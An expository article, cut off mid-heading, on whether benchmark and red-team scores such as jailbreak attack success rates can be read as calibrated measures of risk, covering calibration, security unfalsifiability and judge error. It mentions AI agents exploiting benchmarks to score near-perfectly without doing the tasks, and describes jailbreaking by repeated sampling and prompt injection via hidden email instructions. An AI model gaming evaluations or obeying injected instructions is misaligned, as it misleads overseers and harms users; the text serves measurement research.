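# Whether benchmark and red-team scores can be read as calibrated measures of risk

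## Scores, risk and calibration

Companies, government institutes and independent researchers test software and AI systems for weaknesses, and most of their tests produce a number, such as a count of flaws or the percentage of attacks that succeeded. People tend to read this number as a measure of risk, so that a higher score means more danger and a score twice as high means twice as much. Some numbers can be read in a similar way. For example, anyone can check a forecaster's 30% predictions of rain by looking back over a few years of them and counting how often it rained. Researchers disagree about whether scores from security and safety tests can be read this way too, and about what the scores are useful for if they can't.

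### Four kinds of number

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic ran its OSS Scanner, an automated tool that looks for problems in code, on curl, a widely used tool for internet transfers. It sent curl's maintainers a list of 45 "security vulnerabilities". Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, gives the maintainers' account in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They agreed that five of the 45 were vulnerabilities. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, he classes 36 of the rest as ordinary bugs, three as not even bugs and one as completely wrong. The patch supplied with that last finding would have introduced the flaw it was supposed to fix. The maintainers had also been raising their bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have accepted more than five a year earlier.

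Bug counts are the number of flaws people have confirmed. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at the security firm Aisle found 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any group or individual before them. The project as a whole had confirmed 81 in 2026 when Stenberg wrote in November.

Capability scores record how much a model can do. The benchmark Cybench, for instance, is a fixed set of 40 hacking exercises, and a model that solves 30 of them scores 75%.

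Red-team success rates come from tests in which people or programs play the attacker. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attack goals that a judge, either a person or a model, counts as met. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a team comparing two methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One method succeeds 65% of the time and the other 40%. The first method has the higher success rate, but the claim that it is better in general needs further support.

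People commonly read such figures as probabilities. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. They object that benchmark builders present these proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, usually without a confidence interval.

### What engineers mean by risk

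Engineers gave "risk" a stricter meaning long before anybody tested a chatbot. For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each possible course of events gives a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

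R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

No list of scenarios is complete, so they add a category for everything the analysts have not thought of and ask what probability it should have.

A hazard is a source of danger, while risk also takes probabilities into account. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the *Queen Elizabeth*. The distinction matters for AI because a capability score describes an aspect of the hazard. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in criticizing the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies, which set thresholds for what a model can do but none for expected harm.

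Kaplan and Garrick also object to the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence". Suppose one firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10 million, while another is certain to lose $10,000 each year. Both have an expected loss of $10,000 a year, but only the first risks bankruptcy. Expected damage per year is still a useful summary, and much of what follows uses it, but it omits part of the risk.

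Murray and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that is a good example of a complete statement of risk. It requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. The rule includes an event, a rate and a unit of exposure, and the event makes the severity clear. None of the four kinds of test number has this form as it stands. For example, the count of 45 findings in curl is not tied to a period of time, and the hacking exercises behind the 75% score have no victim.

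### Calibration, and why ranking is not enough

People can check a probability only if they know what it means. Kaplan and Garrick define probability using a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, which are mixed before someone draws one blindfolded. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a sensible person has that the number drawn will be 632 or less. Frequencies set the scale, which people can then use for events that happen only once.

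Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted events happen. If a model assigns a 2% probability to each of 1,000 events, about 20 should occur. If the events are independent, chance could easily produce any total from about 11 to 29. If 60 occur, the stated probabilities were too low by a factor of three. A single event could not have revealed this, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen.

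Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is a score's ability to separate dangerous cases from safe ones. Statisticians usually measure it by pairing every case where the event happened with every case where it did not, and calculating the proportion of pairs in which the first case had the higher score. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A score can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases will turn out badly, and a model assigns those 20 a 90% probability of a bad outcome and the other 980 a 50% probability. The ranking is perfect because every bad case scores higher than every good one, but the probabilities add up to 508 expected bad outcomes instead of 20.

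The usual yardstick for probabilities as a whole goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who wanted a way of grading weather forecasters that they could not play. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version also adds the same term for "no rain", which doubles every score. In Brier's example it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecaster scored 0.095. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster had some skill at telling wet days from dry ones.

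The perfect ranker above scores 0.245 under this formula. A forecast of 2% for all 1,000 cases scores 0.0196, about twelve times better, because it is calibrated, even though it is useless for picking out the bad cases. The ranker is excellent at picking them out but scores worse because its forecasts are badly wrong about how many there are.

The ranker's fault is easy to repair. Relabelling 90% as 100% and 50% as zero reduces the Brier score to zero and leaves the ranking unchanged. In general, analysts make this kind of repair with a link function, a formula that turns scores into probabilities, which they fit to observed outcomes. But nobody could have known the right relabelling without first seeing which cases turned out badly.

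Medical risk models can discriminate about equally well and still differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, both of which British researchers checked on two million patients. The models scored almost the same on discrimination, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a stated risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing by discrimination alone would still have picked NICE Framingham, because its score was slightly higher.

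The same authors describe a model for coronary artery disease whose risk estimates were too high and too extreme when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Refitting improved the calibration, which was possible because doctors knew which patients had the disease. Equivalent records barely exist for AI. Murray and colleagues describe a "paucity of data" on realised harms that can be directly linked to the use of AI systems. For most harms, therefore, nobody can yet check whether AI test scores are calibrated.

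### From 3 in 1,000 to a risk

If testers give a model 1,000 prompts and the judge marks three answers as harmful, the score is 0.3% of the answers to those particular prompts.

The estimand is the exact quantity, in a defined population, that the testers want the score to estimate. It might be the chance that this version of the model gives a harmful answer to a request drawn at random from a year's traffic, or the chance that it gives one to a person who is trying hard to get it. These can differ enormously, and a single score of 0.3% cannot estimate both. Chouldechova and colleagues liken confusing such quantities to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one.

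Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example in which a harmful answer is defined as one that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise but unrelated to safety. Real benchmarks can also lack validity. Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) cites work at UC Berkeley showing that a system can exploit all eight of the prominent AI agent benchmarks studied to get near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

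A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. Yu and colleagues report that safety scores often shift with the random seed, the phrasing of the prompts or the version of the judge. When a test finds only three harmful answers, chance alone could have made the count one or six. Even a reliable score may not be a valid measure of risk, because it can consistently measure something else.

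Even a valid and reliable score of 0.3% is not yet a measure of risk, partly because the test prompts may not be typical of real use. Testers tend to write direct prompts, and 143 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review use isolated, single-turn exchanges, whereas real users carry on conversations.

It also matters how often such requests occur. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in each category of harm by the share of real chatbot queries that fall in that category. On one test, the model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 15.2% of prompts for sexual content, a ratio of about seven. But sexual content was also far commoner in real conversations, at 5.9% of queries against 0.05%. Multiplying out gives roughly 1 exposure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. (Their own table prints a lower figure for sexual content,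 which does not follow from their inputs; two of its results seem to have changed places.)

When the measured rate of harmful answers is low, small errors by the judge can account for most of it. A judge that wrongly flags only 2 in every 1,000 harmless answers would by itself produce about two of the three hits. Judges also miss harmful answers. When Yu and colleagues had a language model grade chatbot replies to troubled teenagers, its labels exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30.

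Finally, estimating risk requires knowing whether a harmful answer leads to harm, and how bad that harm is. A user may ignore the answer or already know what it says.

Yu and colleagues work through a full calculation of this kind for copyright. The example here uses their inputs, but with a failure rate of 0.3% instead of 0.6%. A medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year. If 1% of them are adversarial in the relevant way, the platform receives 36,000 such queries and gives 108 infringing answers. About 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, or one case every four or five years. At $31,591 a case, the expected loss is about $6,800 a year.

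The result is now expressed as a risk, but it is very uncertain. The 1% is the share of queries that are jailbreak-style attempts of any kind. It is used in place of the share that concern copyright, so it must be too high. Using the authors' high-severity figure of $2.9 million instead of the typical damages raises the expected loss to about $630,000 a year, even though the test score is still 0.3%. The authors call their result an illustration of orders of magnitude, which seems right.

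People who work on these problems give four different answers about how to use such scores. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and other sceptics hold that tests can show that a system is insecure but cannot measure how secure it is. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that a score can validly measure one narrow quantity if the testers first define it exactly. Murray and colleagues hold that analysts can turn scores into estimates of risk by putting them into a model of the steps that lead from an attacker to the damage. The leading AI companies' safety frameworks mostly require only that a score trigger the right safeguards when it crosses a threshold, which can be done without converting it into a probability.

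## The view that tests can show insecurity but cannot measure security

Sceptics about security scores start from the fact that attacking a system can prove it has a weakness but not that it has none. Gary McGraw, who later co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, gave this limitation a name in the Dr. Dobb's article *Beyond the Badness-ometer* (2006). The article was about penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Some vendors sold this as a "hacker in a box", a tool that ran a fixed list of attacks against a program without examining its code.

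McGraw argued that if these canned attacks find security problems, the software is in really bad shape. If they all fail, the owner learns only that the software passed those tests. He called a tool that runs such attacks a "badness-ometer", with a scale from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". A reading of zero is therefore closer to a missing value than to a good result. "Let's not celebrate because the badness-ometer read zero," he said in an interview for ADTmag's *Security beyond the Badness-ometers*.

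McGraw supported testing. He hoped everyone would buy a badness-ometer, because people who know they are in deep trouble may do something about it. He also thought penetration testing worked well on networks, where testers know what a correct setup looks like and can check each part of it, such as whether the firewall blocks certain ports and the servers run patched software. Nobody has such a checklist for a program that one company wrote for its own use.

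### Why nobody can observe that a system is secure

Testing a feature is much easier than testing for the absence of attacks. A tester can show that the right password opens an account by typing it in, but showing that nobody can get in without it would require ruling out everything else an attacker might type. A field that takes 20 characters, each from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, accepts about 3.6 × 10³⁹ different entries. Checking them all at a billion tries a second would take about 10²³ years, and would still miss attacks that bypass the password field, such as stealing the backup tapes.

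Attackers also choose their inputs. If one input in a trillion triggers a flaw, ordinary users will rarely encounter it, but an attacker looking for it needs to find it only once.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a short proof of the asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He defined *Y* as the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A successful attack shows that a system is outside *Y*, but no observation can show that a system is inside it, because the protection has to last into an open-ended future and the attack may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record neither proves the password safe nor refutes a prediction that a thief will eventually guess it.

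One successful attack refutes the claim that a system is secure, but no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure, or that some safeguard *X* is necessary for security. To refute the claim about *X*, a critic would have to produce a secure system that lacks *X*, and nobody can observe that a system is secure.

| Claim | Observation that would establish it | Observation that would refute it |
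|---|---|---|
| This system is secure | None | One successful attack |
| This system is insecure | One successful attack | None |
| Safeguard *X* is sufficient | None | A successful attack despite *X* |
| Safeguard *X* is necessary | None | None |
| Under stated conditions, *X* improves outcomes | Better outcomes with *X* | No difference in outcomes |

Unlike a set of tests, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Herley accepts that proofs can show a method to be sufficient, and cryptographers rely on them. But every such proof depends on assumptions about what attackers can do, and an attacker who breaks one of those assumptions can succeed despite the proof.

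The claim that a safeguard makes a system "more secure" is not much easier to refute than the claim that it makes the system secure. It would be supported if people who use the safeguard suffered fewer attacks, but it would not be refuted if they suffered just as many. The safeguard may matter only in circumstances that have not yet arisen, as lifeboats matter only if a ship sinks, or attackers may be using an easier route for now.

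Sometimes the harm is too rare to measure. Herley's example is an attack that hits one user in a million each year. Suppose a safeguard halves that rate, and that ten million people use it while ten million don't. After a year there might be 5 victims in the first group and 10 in the second. Even if the safeguard were useless, chance would divide 15 victims at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. After five years the totals might be 25 and 50, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 200 times.

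People can also make security measurable by defining it as something they can count. They might call a password more secure if it withstands more guesses, then count the guesses with a cracking tool. This is a sound measurement of resistance to guessing, but it doesn't show whether anyone will try to guess the password. Many AI safety scores have the same limitation.

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a safeguard should make a difference, and then compare outcomes. The proof gives the sceptics only limited support, because it depends on the claim having no end date. No observation can refute the claim that someone will eventually break into a system, but anyone could test the claim that attackers will break into 2% of similar systems within a year by following 1,000 of them for that year and counting the break-ins. Herley's argument therefore rules out measuring security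 as such, but not estimating risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. He even calls probabilistic approaches very useful in practice, provided that analysts assume realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and costs.

### A score for "actual security"

One group tried to measure security with the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM), which first came out in 2000 and whose current version dates from 2010. The group promised an accurate measurement of what it called "Actual Security", free of assumptions. In a 2015 survey, 10 of 32 penetration testing providers cited the manual as a source for their own methods. Albrecht and Jensen (2020) criticized the manual's security score in detail in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*.

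The score is called the "rav", and 100 stands for a perfect balance between openings and controls. An auditor first counts the openings, so a server with three open network ports gets three for access. The auditor then counts the controls on each opening, which fall into ten classes such as authentication, confidentiality and alarm. Each class offsets a tenth of an opening, on the assumption that all ten together would close it. The auditor then subtracts for "limitations", the manual's word for vulnerabilities. Auditors can combine results from different audits into one total, which can also include doors and employees. For example, 50 servers tested from the internet and 100 machines tested from inside become 150 targets.

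The equal weights have no justification. If all ten controls together close an opening, it follows that the ten weights add up to one:

w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀ = 1

Infinitely many sets of weights add up to one, so that condition alone doesn't justify giving each control a weight of 1/10. The choice of weights affects the score only when some controls are missing, which is when an owner would want the score. Suppose one server's only control is a password and another's is a log of visitors. Equal weights give both servers a score of 1/10, although only the password keeps intruders out.

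The right weights depend on what the owner is protecting and from whom. But the manual deliberately left risk out of the calculation, on the grounds that it is biased and depends too much on circumstances. Albrecht and Jensen think the manual's designers needed information they did not have, so they counted what they could see. An engineer learns more from being told "telnet is open", which means that an old and insecure way of logging in remotely is available, than from the number the auditor would compute from it.

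This is a strong objection to the rav, but it is based on a close reading of the manual. Albrecht and Jensen chose not to study how well the method works in practice, so they do not show that systems with low scores suffer no more break-ins than systems with high ones. They concede that an empty score can still agree with expert opinion. If the rav placed an unpatched Windows 7 machine above an up-to-date one running OpenBSD, a system known for its security, people would revise the rav rather than their opinion of the two systems. A score adjusted to match experts' judgement could discriminate fairly well between more and less secure systems without measuring how likely a break-in is.

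The failure of one method of measuring security also doesn't show that every method must fail. Cryptographers routinely quantify security, as Albrecht and Jensen point out, but always for a specific goal and kind of attacker.

### No security meter for AI

Organizations are now building tools to measure AI risk and security. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, announced a service that grades more than 40 models from A to F for risk, using over 1,000 prompts that test reliability, over 200 that imitate attacks, and other evidence. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, presents the consortium's jailbreak benchmark as an answer to the challenge of "quantifying AI security". The benchmark compares how safely a system behaves normally and under attack. By McGraw's reasoning, an F from a grading service like the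 Alliance's would be worth knowing about, but an A would mean "who knows".

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published *No Security Meter for AI* in May 2026. Schneier (2026) reproduced its summary in *On AI Security* with the comment "Good report". McGraw, the institute's co-founder, used the same summary as the abstract of a talk at Purdue University scheduled for November 2026.

The institute's main argument is that security is an emergent property of a whole system, meaning it depends on how the parts work together. For example, a company might take a model that answers questions in a chat window and let it read incoming email and make payments. A stranger could then cost the company money by hiding instructions in an email, even though the model and its benchmark scores haven't changed.

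The institute also warns that a model that does well on security tasks may not be secure. Goldman (2026), who attended a meeting of AI security specialists near Washington, reports in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* that McGraw made the same point there. A model that solves 30 of Cybench's 40 hacking exercises may itself be easy to hijack. The score bears on what people could do with the model, which is a separate risk from attacks on the model itself. The institute also criticizes the quality of benchmarks, because publishing them contaminates them.

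The institute thinks AI security in 2026 is about where software security was in 1998. Software security specialists then concentrated on penetration testing and on buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. AI security specialists now talk mostly about red teaming and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, such as an email. Software engineers later began analysing source code, then the design of whole systems, and eventually how companies build software. The institute thinks a similar shift will "probably" work for AI, though it would still not provide a way to measure security.

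The sceptics are right that security is a property of whole systems, so nobody can work out the security of a product from tests of the model alone. But this does not show that the security of the whole product cannot be measured. Safe flight is also a property of a whole system, the aircraft, and aviation regulators set a limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour.

### What a skilled tester can learn

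McGraw's article drew replies within days. In *ddj: beyond the badnessometer*, a post to a secure-coding mailing list, Nash Foster (2006) agreed that penetration tests can never try every attack, but argued that good testers keep up with the latest attack methods, so what they try resembles what real attackers would try. McGraw's harshest remarks were about canned tests and apply less well to a tester who adapts to what they find.

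Foster also argued that owners often need to support a modest claim, such as that known automatic attacks don't work on an application, or that the latest patch hasn't changed how it performs under test. A test can support claims like these. Only a test of the finished installation shows which parts of it an attacker can reach. This is a difficulty for the institute's position, because if security belongs to the whole system, that is a reason to test the whole system.

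The time a skilled tester needs to break in is also informative. Suppose the same team gets into one system in 2 hours and another in 300. At $200 an hour, the break-ins cost $400 and $60,000. A thief with similar skills who expects to gain $5,000 would attack only the first system. This fits the view of Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who told Goldman that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt and that the goal is to make new exploits difficult and costly to find.

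Still, the 300 hours apply only to one team and its methods. Once somebody publishes the attack, other attackers can copy it with almost no effort. If the team gives up after 300 hours, the owner learns only that the team would have needed more than 300 hours. Such figures also go out of date. Rob van der Veer, who led the Washington meeting, warned that new models can find weaknesses in AI systems faster and at scale. Time to break in is a better measure than a pass on prewritten tests, but estimating risk from it requires knowing who the attackers are and what they stand to gain.

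### Assurance of the building process

The institute would rather have companies manage risk through good assurance processes, meaning checks on how they design and build a system. The example it takes from ordinary software is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). According to Black Duck, the company behind it, BSIMM documents 128 security activities observed at firms and does not prescribe any of them. The latest edition covers 111 organisations, according to TechIntelPro's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026).

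Looking at process makes sense because a design review can remove a whole class of attacks before anyone writes the code, while a tester who finds one way in has often found only one of several. But a record of what firms do cannot show by itself that these practices prevent break-ins. Albrecht and Jensen quote Rana Ahmed's complaint, from an overview of security metrics, that such metrics "measure the existence of controls" and not how effective they are.

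Herley's argument applies fully here, because nobody can refute a claim like "firms that do this are more secure" without data on outcomes. He warns that lists of safeguards tend only to grow, since each new attack is a reason to add a safeguard but no observation is ever a reason to remove one. Password advice shows how demanding such lists can become. A person who used a different random password for each of 100 accounts, at a moderate strength of 40 bits each, would have to memorise as much information as the first 1,362 places of pi.

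Testing whether BSIMM activities work would mean comparing break-ins, over a stated period, at similar firms that do different numbers of the activities. A careless comparison could mislead. Suppose that each year 6 of every 100 firms with many activities report a break-in, compared with 4 of every 100 firms with few. The activities might be useless, but large firms might also attract more attackers and be able to afford more activities, or firms with better monitoring might notice break-ins that others miss.

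The process measure does not yet exist for AI. In May 2026 McGraw and the security executive Phil Venables discussed on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast when an AI version of BSIMM might appear. Until then, companies that follow the institute's advice have to borrow practices from ordinary software. They will need records of break-ins at AI systems to find out which of these help.

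## The view that a score can validly measure one narrowly defined quantity

Herley's remedy for vague security claims was to state the conditions under which a safeguard should help and then compare outcomes. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask people who report attack success rates to do something similar. Their 2024 paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, argued that people generally should not compare these rates across time, settings or systems. Their more permissive 2025 paper, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, sets out conditions under which a comparison is sound and shows that some well-known studies do not meet them.

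### Defining the quantity

In computer security, a threat model describes what attackers want and what they can do. Chouldechova and colleagues add probabilities to it. Their version has three parts:

M = (s, D, C)

The success criterion *s* is a rule for deciding whether any given response to a request is one the testers want to prevent. *D* is the distribution of goals, or how likely each harmful request is. *C* is the set of conditions, such as the system's settings and the attacker's knowledge and resources. Together these define the estimand α, the probability that an attacker with a goal drawn from *D*, working under *C*, gets a response that meets *s*.

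Testers never observe α itself. They use a finite list of requests in place of *D* and a judge in place of *s*. For example, if a company forbids its model to help with political campaigns, *s* might be the ruling that the company's policy experts would give on each response, and the judge might be another language model with a page of instructions. The judge's verdicts matter only as a stand-in for the experts' rulings.

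On this view, two success rates are comparable if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately estimates its own quantity (measurement validity). Suppose a company reports a success rate of 12% for last year's model and 8% for this year's. The comparison lacks coherence if attackers had ten tries at each request last year and one this year. It lacks validity if this year's judge misses more harmful answers than last year's.

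Running the same test on two systems does not guarantee that it measures the same quantity in both. A fixed benchmark stops measuring what it used to once a developer trains a model on its questions. Sometimes measuring the same quantity requires different tests. For example, anyone comparing toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxicity but different prompts for each language.

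The list of requests can also be a poor stand-in for *D*. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaking methods. Ten of the requests concerned political activities, a category in which Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could help with something, and a model that answers "yes" has not yet done anything forbidden.

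Comparisons between categories of harm have a related problem, because nobody has matched them for difficulty. A list might contain easy requests for adult content and very hard ones for hate speech. The comparison would make sense if the requests in both categories came from those that people actually send.

### Counting repeated tries

Because an attack success rate is a share of goals, it depends on how many tries each goal gets, and studies differ on this. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is:

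1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try (*p* = 0.01), the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries (*K* = 392) is about 98%. Its success rate can therefore be reported as 98% if one success in 392 tries is enough to count.

Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests to the chat model Llama 2 13B, against 31% for an established method, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Their method generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. The established method generated only one response. So the 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the chance that a single response does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 tries as well. They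 did not run that test, and the published figures don't show whether the new method is better.

To test how much plain repetition can achieve, they put Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 7B chat model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods had scored 88% on this model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute a high success rate over many tries to a sophisticated method unless its inventors have also tested plain repetition.

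The success rate on a single try does not determine the rate over many tries. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If each request instead succeeds one time in five, the single-try rate is also 20%, but after 49 tries practically every request has succeeded at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in the larger Llama 2 chat model. Making its answers more random left the single-try rate at about 20% except at the highest settings, but raised the rate over 49 tries, because more requests went from having no chance of success to having a small one.

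*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after *N* tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a). The exponent *a* is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. Ten times as many tries reduce that share to a tenth of its previous value when *a* = 1, but only to about 56% when *a* = 0.25.

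The number of responses each jailbreak method may generate can change which one looks best. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on the model Vicuna. The first led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When both could generate at most five, the first trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also changed how the first method organised its search, so the response limits may not explain the whole reversal.

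A single try can be the right count for a question about a casual user, and hundreds of tries can be right for a question about an attacker who can automate requests.

### Judges that make mistakes

Even when two rates count the same thing, the judge can distort them. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one try per request, real successes make up a fraction α of the responses and add TPR × α to the expected success rate. The other responses make up 1 − α and add FPR × (1 − α). On average, therefore:

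E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

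For system A the expected rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for system B it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. System B looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to label its answers harmful. The developers of one jailbreaking method noticed a similar problem with a real model, Claude 2.1. Their judges often mistook its distinctive style of safe response for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

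Repeated tries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a system never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.995^392, or 86%, which would become the system's measured attack success rate.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same set of responses, in which the models Llama 2 and Llama 3 each responded to 520 requests. According to one researcher's labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The judge that comes with HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, with rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's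 moderation tool made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%.

The two judges made different kinds of errors. HarmBench's judge missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama 3, and 14 of the 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the researcher had not counted as successes, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

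Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success rather than from mistakes. The simplest kind of judge searches a response for stock phrases of refusal and counts a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. Every request eventually succeeded by this test, but 50% did when a language model also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. One jailbreaking method scored 96.0% by the first test and 2.7% by the second. The researchers read 50 of its responses from one model and found that 31 restated the request instead of answering it.

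A judge's error rates therefore mean little until somebody has defined success. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left the definition to the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had marked as harmful. The human labellers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Four other judges did little better than guessing on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. This overstates how badly they would do on ordinary output, because the first judge had already misclassified every harmless response in the sample. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding more judges may not solve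 the problem.

### Correcting for the judge

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B, so the false difference disappears. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction works only if the judge's TPR is higher than its FPR.

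To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses by hand. Using the same rates for every system can distort comparisons, as Wan and colleagues' data show. HarmBench's judge detected 17 of 22 real successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3. Pooling the two models gives a TPR of 56% and an FPR of 0.6%. With these pooled rates, the formula changes Llama 2's score from 4.4% to 6.9% and Llama 3's from 1.9% to 2.4%. The gap grows from 2.5 points to 4.5, with Llama 2 still higher, although the human labels put Llama 3 higher, at 5.0% against 4.2%. Separate error rates for each model necessarily reproduce the human figures, because the rates are calculated from the same labels.

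The correction also magnifies errors when the judge is poor. An error of one percentage point in the raw success rate becomes 1.7 points when TPR − FPR is 0.6, and 10 points when it is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case from a comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge's TPR − FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

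The labelled sample also has to resemble the responses whose scores the testers want to correct. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies the correction to judges' results on several subsets of a test, using error rates from the whole test. The subsets were easier than the whole test, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracies came out above 100%.

Fiedler recommends labelling some responses from each system, publishing the judge's error rates for each system, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, reports the uncorrected violation rate as its main result and gives the corrected rate beside it as a check. This caution seems sensible, because a corrected rate can look more trustworthy than the small labelled sample behind it justifies.

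### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

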